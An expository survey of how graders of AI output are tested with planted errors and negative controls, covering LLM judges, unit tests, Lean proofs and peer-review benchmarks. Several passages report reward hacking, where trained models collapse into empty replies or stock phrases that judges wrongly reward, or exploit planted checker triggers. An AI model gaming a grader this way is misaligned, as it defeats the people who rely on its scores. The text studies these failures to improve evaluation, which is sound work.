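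An empty reply doesn't match any ordinary answer key, so we learn little from testing a matcher with one. Near misses are more informative. In an audit, Xin found a matcher that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests mostly err by accepting faulty programs, as the previous section's surviving mutants would suggest. According to Gupta and Joshi, models' scores on HumanEval fell by up to 19–29% when Liu and colleagues gave each problem about 80 times as many tests. But a larger suite can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were faulty.

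Graders of the same kind can err in either direction, accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. A persistent search found wrong patches that passed weak test suites. When a language model wrote extra tests to repair those suites, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean, a widely used proof checker, should accept only valid proofs. But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's formal language, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful. Suppose a problem concerns the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the translator accidentally writes "less than 1 and greater than 10". No number fits this description, so any claim about all such numbers is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

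A tester can look for contradictory assumptions by keeping the assumptions and negating the conclusion. If Lean accepts proofs of both the original and the negated version, nothing satisfies the assumptions. This control does not catch a statement that makes sense but differs from the intended problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five benchmarks of formal mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by a mechanical proof. Some were vacuous statements, which raise scores, and others were statements that nobody can prove, which lower them. The problem also occurs when a program translates answers into formal statements. One system that did this and then proved the statements was right about 84.5% of the answers it accepted, so about 15.5% of its passes were false.

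### Replies without content

A model judge usually receives the question, a reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply agrees with the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges ten replies that contained no answer, only a single symbol or a stock phrase that announces a solution. They used five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems and general knowledge. The table also gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary replies marked by people.

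| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Empty of content but accepted, average | Worst combination of reply and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

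Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o grade ordinary replies equally accurately, but Qwen accepts content-free ones more than four times as often. A grader's accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore a poor predictor of how often it accepts content-free ones. A low false-pass rate alone doesn't make a good grader either. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest content-free replies in its family but hardly agreed with human markers.

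The rates also vary widely with the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the content-free replies on a mixture of subjects and 28% on olympiad problems. On the olympiad problems, o1 accepted 0.4%, but it accepted 18% on school arithmetic, its worst set. A developer who ran the control on only one set could easily conclude, wrongly, that either judge was safe.

When the question was removed from the prompt, leaving only the reference and the reply, Qwen2.5 72B's rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. With the question included, the judge may have been checking whether the reference answered it and paying little attention to the reply. On general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Asking judges to reason before deciding and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower the average, which fell from 67% to 51% for the 72B model but rose from 13%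 to 40% for the 7B model.

Zhao and colleagues built their own remedy, Master-RM. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train the judge. No fragment was identical to a test reply, but many were of a similar kind.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each of ten required elements was present in an answer. The researchers had deliberately removed some elements, either leaving a gap or inserting a passage of similar length and topic but different content. The judge marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present and only 0.1% of the present ones as absent. This test is stricter than one with empty replies because the rest of the answer is real. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*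 (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, by attaching explanations to candidate answers. A plausible explanation made every judge except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna more inclined to accept the answer.

Model judges can also give high scores to answers that the source text doesn't support or that are plainly wrong. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a competition in which judges scored answers from 0 to 100 according to a given text. Some of the questions belonged to other texts. One item paired a passage about a political party's election committee with a question about making insulin. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave 95 to an answer explaining how bacteria produce insulin, although nothing in the passage supported it. That answer was sensible for the question, so the judge failed only to apply the rule that answers must come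 from the text. In another example, it accepted a wrong answer. The correct reply was "true" followed by the name of a section, and Gemma gave 100 both to that reply and to "false" with the same section.

### Two copies of the same answer

Some judges compare two answers and pick the better one. The simplest negative control for them is a pair of identical answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor in complete darkness.

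The researchers tested two judges, each with neutral and with stricter instructions, on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public collection in which each question comes with a better answer and worse ones. For each question, the judge compared two copies of the better answer and, separately, the better answer and a worse one of similar length. It could pick either answer or declare a tie.

| Judge and instructions | Preferred one of two copies | Picked the better answer | Tied | Picked the worse answer |
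|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 of 204 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 of 204 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 of 204 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 of 204 | 14 | 28 |

All four versions passed the test that paired identical answers. But a judge that always declared a tie would pass it too, so the pairs with a better answer are needed as a positive control. On those pairs, Usami and colleagues required a judge to pick the better answer at least 75% of the time, after allowing for sampling error. Both strict versions fell short. Qwen3.6 did so by half a percentage point, which means little, but strict instructions made Qwen2.5 declare a tie on a third of these pairs.

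Tests with identical pairs can also miss a bias that appears when the answers differ. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B tied on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. But when it judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, with each pair shown in both orders, it chose the same position both times for 58 of them. It also picked a winner in all 40 trials where both answers were empty. Those 40 trials repeated a single prompt, so they amount to little more than one observation, but they show why empty and ordinary pairs need separate counts. Pooling the results for identical ordinary pairs and empty pairs with those for pairs of blank spaces gives a failure rate of 67%, which doesn't describe the judge's behaviour on either ordinary or empty pairs.

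A harder null test uses answers that differ in wording but are known to be equally good. The team wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct programs and a faulty one, and confirmed which were correct by running them on every permitted input. Three newer judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, called every pair of correct programs a tie and also met the 75% requirement on pairs that included a faulty program.

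Success on those tasks did not guarantee success elsewhere. With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers on 2 of the 102 RewardBench questions, too many to show that its true rate is below 5%. Another judge passed both tests on 485 further questions, but with strict instructions it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 trials that tested precise instruction-following. Accuracy also depends on prompt design. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was 99.6% accurate in its basic configuration and 82.3% in another.

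### One number for both kinds of error

To compare graders, Gupta and Joshi use a quantity called J, or Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-reject rate.

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0. A negative J means that wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

| Grader | False-pass rate | False-reject rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
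| Answer matcher, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

J affects the learning signal when a grader's verdicts serve as training rewards. In a common method, the model writes several replies to a question, and training compares each reply's reward with the group's average. The grader rewards a right answer with probability 1 minus the false-reject rate, and a wrong answer with probability equal to the false-pass rate. J is the difference between these probabilities, so a grader with a J of 0.5 gives, on average, half the learning signal of a perfect one.

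The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two probabilities, measures how much one pass tells us about one answer, and a grader with a lower J can have a higher Bayes factor. The checker described earlier, which passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.90 and a Bayes factor of 19. AceMath-7B-RM has a J of only 0.59 but a Bayes factor of about 30. A single pass from AceMath-7B-RM is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is right, even though the first checker is better for training as measured by J.

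In theory, if errors occur at random, the model learns more slowly as J approaches 0, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below it. Experiments partly support this. When Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct verdicts. With half the verdicts reversed (J = 0), it learned nothing. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed (J = 0.4). Rad and colleagues found that, at the same J, false passes did more harm than false rejects.

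### Error rates that change during training

The calculation with J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose a grader is perfect except that it accepts any reply containing a certain phrase, which the untrained model uses in 1% of its wrong answers. A control run before training would give a false-pass rate of 1% and a J of 0.99. Training then makes rewarded replies more common, and on questions the model cannot solve, only replies with the phrase are rewarded. If the phrase spreads to 90% of the model's wrong answers, the same grader will have a false-pass rate of 90% and a J of 0.10.

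Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses of this kind in a checker for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with one of them ended with 0.6% of its answers right, against 85.6% with a correct checker. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it at the start.

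A judge's natural weaknesses can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues discovered one when a training run collapsed. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept rewarding them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the replies had become one stock phrase. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Testing the judge on an empty reply beforehand would probably have exposed the weakness.

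Training a model against a grader that passes some wrong answers does not always make those answers more common. When Zhang trained a model against MBPP's incomplete tests, the share of faulty programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on other problems hardly changed. This is probably because each gap was specific to one task's tests, so the model had no general trick to learn.

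A grader may also get worse because the answers improve. One judge without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones, whose mistakes are presumably harder to see. That comparison did not involve training, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize a similar drift in graders that have an answer key. The collapsed runs are an extreme case of this drift, though, because by the end the grader was wrongly passing nearly every reply.

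For this reason they recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own replies, at the start and end of training. Repairing a known weakness can leave others. Li and colleagues retrained their judge on the replies it had wrongly accepted, which prevented the collapses, but a fresh search found new replies that it accepted 9–31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues substituted a perfect checker at regular intervals. They had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

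## How many errors planted in papers do human and AI reviewers find?

When a scientist submits a paper, the journal asks other experts to look for faults and advise whether to publish it. These reviewers aren't told whether the paper contains errors or where they are. To measure how well reviewers find errors, researchers have planted some in papers and counted how many the reviewers reported. Early studies tested people, and recent ones have mostly tested AI systems.

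### Human reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, describe a large trial that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran with 607 of its own reviewers. They randomly divided the reviewers into three groups. One group attended a workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and the third had no training. They sent the reviewers one paper before the training, another after it and a third about six months later.

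Each paper reported a medical trial that had already been through peer review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) reports that the researchers removed the authors' names and added nine major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), they also added five minor errors, and each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers.

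In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing about 70%. They found only about one of the five minor errors. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 major errors. It would have been about 1.4 at most if all reviewers had been equally likely to catch any given error, so some reviewers were much better or more thorough than others.

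Some of the misses may have been harmless. Del Mar and Hoffmann advise a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw to report it and stop. A reviewer who followed this advice could miss eight errors and still keep a bad paper out of the journal. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

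According to a summary by the non-profit ASAPbio, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon after the training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Because all three papers contained planted errors, the trial cannot show whether training made reviewers better at telling bad papers from good ones or just harsher. A Cochrane review found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

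### How hard are the errors?

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. He drew them from a list of 62 kinds, including faults in statistics, measurement and causal reasoning. Language models found practically all the errors in his first set, so he revised them several times, often making them harder to find by deleting text instead of changing it. He then tested general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

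| System | Planted errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. With only 100 errors, a score of 71 has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

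Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from combining systems that miss different ones. Combining systems also produces a lot to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's full ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used a more systematic method to make errors hard to find. They started with papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 listed each paper's main claims and altered the text so that one claim no longer held. The same model discarded errors it judged too easy, then tried to find the remaining ones in the altered papers. The researchers also discarded the errors the model found, which by their count were 53% of GPT 5's remaining errors and 47% of Gemini's.

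This left 713 paper-error pairs. Five models each read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. GPT 5 did best, but its first choice contained the error only 9% of the time, and its full list included it 39.1% of the time. These rates apply to errors that a strong model had already failed to find. When GPT 5 tried again on the errors it had written and missed, it scored 31%, but this time it had the PDF instead of the source file and the scoring was more lenient.

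A low score on such a benchmark may therefore depend as much on how the researchers selected the errors as on the reviewer. Litvak's models would have scored close to 100% if he had kept his first set.

### Missing information

In Litvak's study, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. For one of them, he removed the researchers' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked.

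A wrong number often contradicts another number in the same paper, but a deleted sentence may leave no contradiction, so the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, a test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and altered documents.

People miss omissions too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of medical trials. These deficiencies had not been planted. Cochrane found that emailing reviewers to remind them of checklist items probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were.

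It is also harder to say whether an omission is an error, because a study may be sound even if its report doesn't mention registration. Litvak answers that a careful reviewer would at least ask. That is reasonable, but failing to ask about an omission is less serious than failing to notice a false result. Litvak does not say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so we can't calculate a miss rate for omissions from these seven misses.

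### Kind and seriousness of error

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review). They used four kinds of error, in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency, and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. They call this grade severity, meaning how wrong the paper is, but Mayo uses the word for how demanding a test is.

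A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A clear one gave a program's new running time as 6 minutes instead of 4, which didn't match the stated speedup of about 200 times from 13 hours. A blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140. The citation errors ranged from a slightly altered figure to a reversal of the cited paper's conclusion.

Each paper had three altered copies, each containing one error of every kind, and one copy with no planted errors. Across the three altered copies, each kind of error appeared once at each grade. The twelve systems that reviewed the papers included single language models, the coding agent Claude Code and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with programs for checking calculations. Some systems received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received Skepthical's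 full 978-line instructions.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 ± 13% | 80 ± 11% | 74 ± 10% | 82 ± 9% | 71 ± 6% | 77 ± 6% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 18 ± 9% | 80 ± 12% | 76 ± 12% | 73 ± 11% | 61 ± 7% | 81 ± 5% |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 27 ± 11% | 91 ± 8% | 71 ± 14% | 56 ± 16% | 61 ± 5% | 73 ± 9% |
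| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 ± 6% | 13 ± 13% | 2 ± 4% | 27 ± 12% | 12 ± 6% | 11 ± 6% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 ± 6% | 1 ± 1% | 2 ± 2% |

The columns for the four kinds of error cover astrophysics only. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers estimated by repeatedly resampling the 15 papers in each field. Most of the margins for a single kind of error are around ten points, so the table can distinguish 47% from 18% but not 76% from 74%.

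The figures for citations are low because a reviewer can only tell whether a paper misreports its source by reading the source or already knowing it. Skepthical always tries to download the cited papers it checks. Claude Code could have done so but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical had no such advantage, and GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors instead of 18%, probably because it already knew more of that literature. An overall detection rate would not have shown these differences.

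The next table gives detection rates by grade, averaged over the systems that found more than a negligible number of errors.

| Kind of error | Astrophysics: subtle, clear, blatant | Machine learning: subtle, clear, blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
| General | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

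Grading planted errors by subtlety helps readers judge which errors a reviewer can be trusted to find. Given the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in the machine-learning papers, including all the blatant ones but only 47% of the subtle ones. Its detection rate for an error like a wrong second decimal place is likely to be nearer 47%. Its overall rate would have been lower on a benchmark with a larger share of subtle errors.

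If reviewers catch blatant errors more often than subtle ones, that is also some evidence that they are responding to the error itself. If they noticed only traces of the editing, such as a clumsy sentence, they might catch both kinds about equally often. After correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant in astrophysics for citations, and in machine learning for everything except general errors.

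The general errors do not fit because their grades measure how much an error matters, not how hard it is to notice. Errors graded subtle included spelling mistakes, which are trivial but easy to spot. Errors graded clear included references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper, and a reviewer can discover these only by searching for the evidence.

### False alarms on clean copies

A reviewer that complained about every sentence would catch every planted error, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in 512 comments, but some of the other comments may well identify real faults that were in the papers before he altered them.

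Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also had each system review the clean copies. They checked its criticisms and defined its false-positive rate as the share that were clearly wrong. In astrophysics, the rate was below 9% for every system except the two small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and PaperAudit-Bench. In machine learning, six of the nine other systems had rates below 10%, while the three single models with full instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

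This rate is the share of criticisms that are false, not the share of sound passages that a reviewer criticises, so it can rise while the number of false criticisms falls. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were false. With full instructions, it made 69, of which 9 (13%) were false.

Without clean copies, two reviewers with quite different false-positive rates could look the same. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a shorter, 471-word set of instructions. With these, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, not significantly different from Skepthical's 70.6%. But the single models' false-positive rates with these instructions were 17–27%, versus 2.8% for Skepthical.

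That comparison needs some caution because the researchers checked criticisms of mathematics with Skepthical's own mathematics module, and most of the extra false alarms were about mathematics. If the module makes the same mistake when reviewing a paper and when checking the review, a false alarm from Skepthical will count as correct.

The clean copies are real preprints, so they contain errors too. Someone has to judge whether each criticism of them is justified, without a list of planted errors to check against. Three language models judged general criticisms and often disagreed. The correlations between pairs of judges were only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for deciding whether a review had caught a planted error. The false-alarm rates are therefore less reliable than the detection rates.

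### Does the comment match the error?

Reviewers describe faults in their own words, so someone has to decide whether a comment refers to the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review and the list of planted errors to three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used the majority decision, and one model rechecked uncertain cases using the whole paper. The three models agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions and showed no sign of favouring reviews by models from their own company, but this doesn't rule out that all three were too ready to count a comment as a match.

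To check for this, one of the researchers scored the reviews of a single paper without seeing the models' decisions. The researcher agreed with the models in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had counted an error as found and the researcher did not. The detection rate for this paper was 34.8% by the models' scoring and 31.1% by the researcher's.

Xi and colleagues asked for passages instead of comments, which makes part of the scoring mechanical. They count how many words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the passage the model named into the one containing the error, and calculate

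similarity = 1 − (number of word changes) / (number of words in the longer passage).

If two 20-word passages differ in four words, their similarity is 0.8. A model gets credit if the similarity is above 0.5, even if only part of one passage matches the other, or if a judging model classifies the passages as matching. Limits on the number and length of passages prevent a model from scoring well by highlighting the whole paper. But because only the passage is scored, a model that picks the right sentence for the wrong reason also gets credit.

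Two people independently scored 285 of these results and disagreed on 32. On the 253 where they agreed, the automatic score differed from theirs seven times, wrongly crediting six catches and missing one. Xi and colleagues report this as an agreement of 0.93, compared with 0.73 between the two people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The comparison makes the automatic score look better than it should, because its figure leaves out the 32 results that people found hard to decide.

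In both studies, automatic scoring slightly overstated how many errors the reviewers had found. Litvak also used a model as judge but only spot-checked its decisions, and he did not check all 100 planted errors by hand, so the uncertainty in his figure of 71 is larger than the sampling margin of nine points.

### Rates from different benchmarks

The system in *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and evidence. On an existing set of papers with planted logical errors, its reviews identified 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best rival tested. The 27% is much lower than what Litvak or Zubeldia and colleagues report, but the tests have little in common, so it doesn't show that the system is a worse reviewer than those that scored 71%.

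| Study | Planted errors | What the reviewer produces | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | nine major ones in each medical paper | an ordinary review | 29–33% on average |
| Litvak | ten in each psychology paper, some by deletion | comments on the paper | 71% at best |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | four in each altered copy, at three grades | a referee report | 71% and 81% at best, by field |
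| Xi and colleagues | one in each machine-learning paper, filtered for difficulty | up to ten passages | 39% at best |
| Fang and colleagues | logical errors | a full review with strengths and weaknesses | 27% at best |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate varied widely with the test. It caught 42% of Litvak's errors. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, it caught 12% in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning with the one-sentence request, and 37% in astrophysics and 51% in machine learning with full instructions. The ranking of the systems can also change, since Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 with full instructions in astrophysics but not in machine learning.

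Agreement between benchmarks can be just as misleading. Litvak notes that his results are very similar to those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose best system caught 71.6% of planted errors across eight subjects. But Litvak's figure depends on how many times he revised his planted errors to make them harder to find.

The AI systems' higher scores do not show that they review better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers. The human reviewers read different papers, each with 14 planted errors, and could reasonably stop after finding one fatal flaw. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers, far more than most people would write. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same altered and clean papers, instructions and comment limit.

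## What does the rejection rate on planted errors say about real errors?

Suppose a tester plants 30 errors and the checker rejects them all. The checker may still accept some wrong answers, since a checker that accepts 5% of them has about a 21% chance of rejecting 30 in a row. Rejecting every planted error therefore only limits how large a share of wrong answers the checker can be accepting, and that limit applies to real errors only if they are like the planted ones.

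### How many planted errors are enough

Let b be the false-pass rate. If the checker's verdicts on different errors are independent, it rejects all n planted errors with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of b that makes this probability 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Planted errors, all rejected | Upper bound on the false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
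| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a checker rejects all n planted errors, and n is at least 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it accepts such errors is approximately 3 divided by n. If the checker accepts one of 30 planted errors instead of none, the exact bound rises from 9.5% to 14.9%.

The formula holds only if every planted error is a separate observation. Suppose a tester makes 300 mutants of a program by changing each of 30 lines in ten ways. Google's engineers found that tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them. If that were always true, the tester would have only 30 observations, and the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

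The formula also assumes that the planted errors are a random sample of the errors that matter. That is much harder to arrange, because nobody has a list of all the mistakes an AI system or a programmer might make.

### Errors of the wrong kind

Suppose 80% of real errors are of a kind that the checker passes 2% of the time, such as slips in arithmetic. The other 20% are of a kind that it passes 90% of the time, such as misread questions. The true false-pass rate is

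0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.196, or 19.6%.

A tester who plants only arithmetic slips will estimate a miss rate of about 2%. Planting more of them will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. With 30 such errors, the checker has a 55% chance of rejecting them all. If it does, the tester will report an upper bound of 9.5%, about half the true miss rate.

The difference affects how far to trust an answer. The earlier calculation assumed 70% confidence before the check and a checker that passes 95% of right answers. Under those assumptions, a pass would raise confidence to 99% if the false-pass rate were 2%, but only to 92% at the true rate of 19.6%.

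The tester may not know how the checker treats the missing kind, but may have a rough idea of how common it is. If u is the share of real errors that belong to kinds nobody planted, and b is the false-pass rate on the others, the overall rate can be at most

(1 − u)·b + u.

In the example this worst case is 21.6%, close to the true figure because the checker is almost blind to misread questions.

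The false-pass rate depends on the mix of errors that reaches the checker, which may differ from the mix originally made. Suppose the AI system makes 80 arithmetic slips and 20 misreadings, and runs a quick test before submitting its answers. If the test removes 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings, 8 slips and 20 misreadings are left. The checker will accept about 18 of these 28 wrong answers, so its false-pass rate is now 65%, although the checker has not changed.

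### Estimating how many errors remain

Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed in 1972 that planted errors could also help estimate how many real errors remain in a program. His method, error seeding, is like estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing tagged fish and later checking what share of them are caught.

Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. The testers found 75% of the planted errors. If they also found 75% of the real ones, the program had 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, and 10 remain. But if real errors are only half as likely to be found, the testers found 37.5% of them, so the program had 80 and 50 remain.

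The test doesn't show which is right, because the testers would report the same 15 and 30 in both cases. Even if the planted errors are representative, the estimate is rough. With 15 found out of 20, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total number of real errors between 33 and 59. The errors Litvak planted in psychology papers may also be unrepresentative, so a reviewer that finds 71% of them may find a different share of the authors' own mistakes.

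One alternative uses only real errors. If one reviewer finds 24 errors and another finds 20, with 12 in common, the first reviewer has found 60% of the second one's errors. That suggests a total of 24 / 0.6 = 40. But if some errors are easier to spot than others, both reviewers will tend to find those, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Mutants and real bugs

Software engineers can compare planted errors with real ones because projects keep records of fixed bugs. Andrews (2005) reported that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Planted errors can therefore make a checker look either better or worse than it is. In Mills's example, if the testers had found 90% of the real errors and 75% of the planted ones, only about three real errors would remain.

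The evidence in 2005 was thin, since all the real faults came from one program of about 6,000 lines. Just, Jalali and colleagues used 357 real faults from five Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines, and about 230,000 mutants in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They wanted to know whether the coupling effect holds for real faults, that is, whether tests that detect simple mutants also detect real faults.

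When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that would have exposed it. For each fault, Just and colleagues ran two test suites, one with this test and one without it, on mutants of the corrected program. If the new test killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they called the fault coupled to that mutant. Of the faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant.

The link was often weak. New tests that ran lines the old tests had never reached killed 28 more mutants on average. Those that reached no new lines killed only two more on average, and 40% of them killed none.

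Just and colleagues also examined the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant.

| Why no mutant was coupled to the fault | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool makes this kind of change, but not thoroughly enough | 25 | looking for the first full stop in a name instead of the last |
| The tool lacks a suitable kind of change | 7 | forgetting to convert special characters before putting text on a web page |
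| No obvious kind of change would work | 63 | using the wrong algorithm |

One of the 63 faults was in how a mathematics library checked whether either of two numbers was zero. The program multiplied them and tested whether the product was zero. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the product of two extremely small nonzero numbers to zero.

These are all faults that somebody found. The researchers began with 1,179 recorded fixes and kept those where they could rebuild the faulty and fixed versions, reproduce the fault with a test and separate the fix from other changes. The collection therefore excludes bugs that nobody has noticed, which may well be less like mutants than the bugs developers catch.

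Wider sets of mutants are coupled to more of the real faults. In *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016) created mutants by replacing names and values in a program with others from the same project. Together, the new and standard mutants were coupled to 80% of 253 real faults, but there were about four times as many new mutants as standard ones.

### Does a higher mutation score mean fewer missed bugs?

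When a mutant is coupled to a real fault, one test detects both, but that doesn't mean a test suite with a higher mutation score will find more bugs. To test whether it does, Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 test suites and compared suites that detected a given real fault with suites that missed it. They counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation score with a probability of 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program, where 0.5 would be chance.

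Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison ignored the size of the suites. A suite with more tests will tend to kill more mutants and find more bugs, even if mutants and bugs have little to do with each other. The team drew thousands of random test suites for each fault, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

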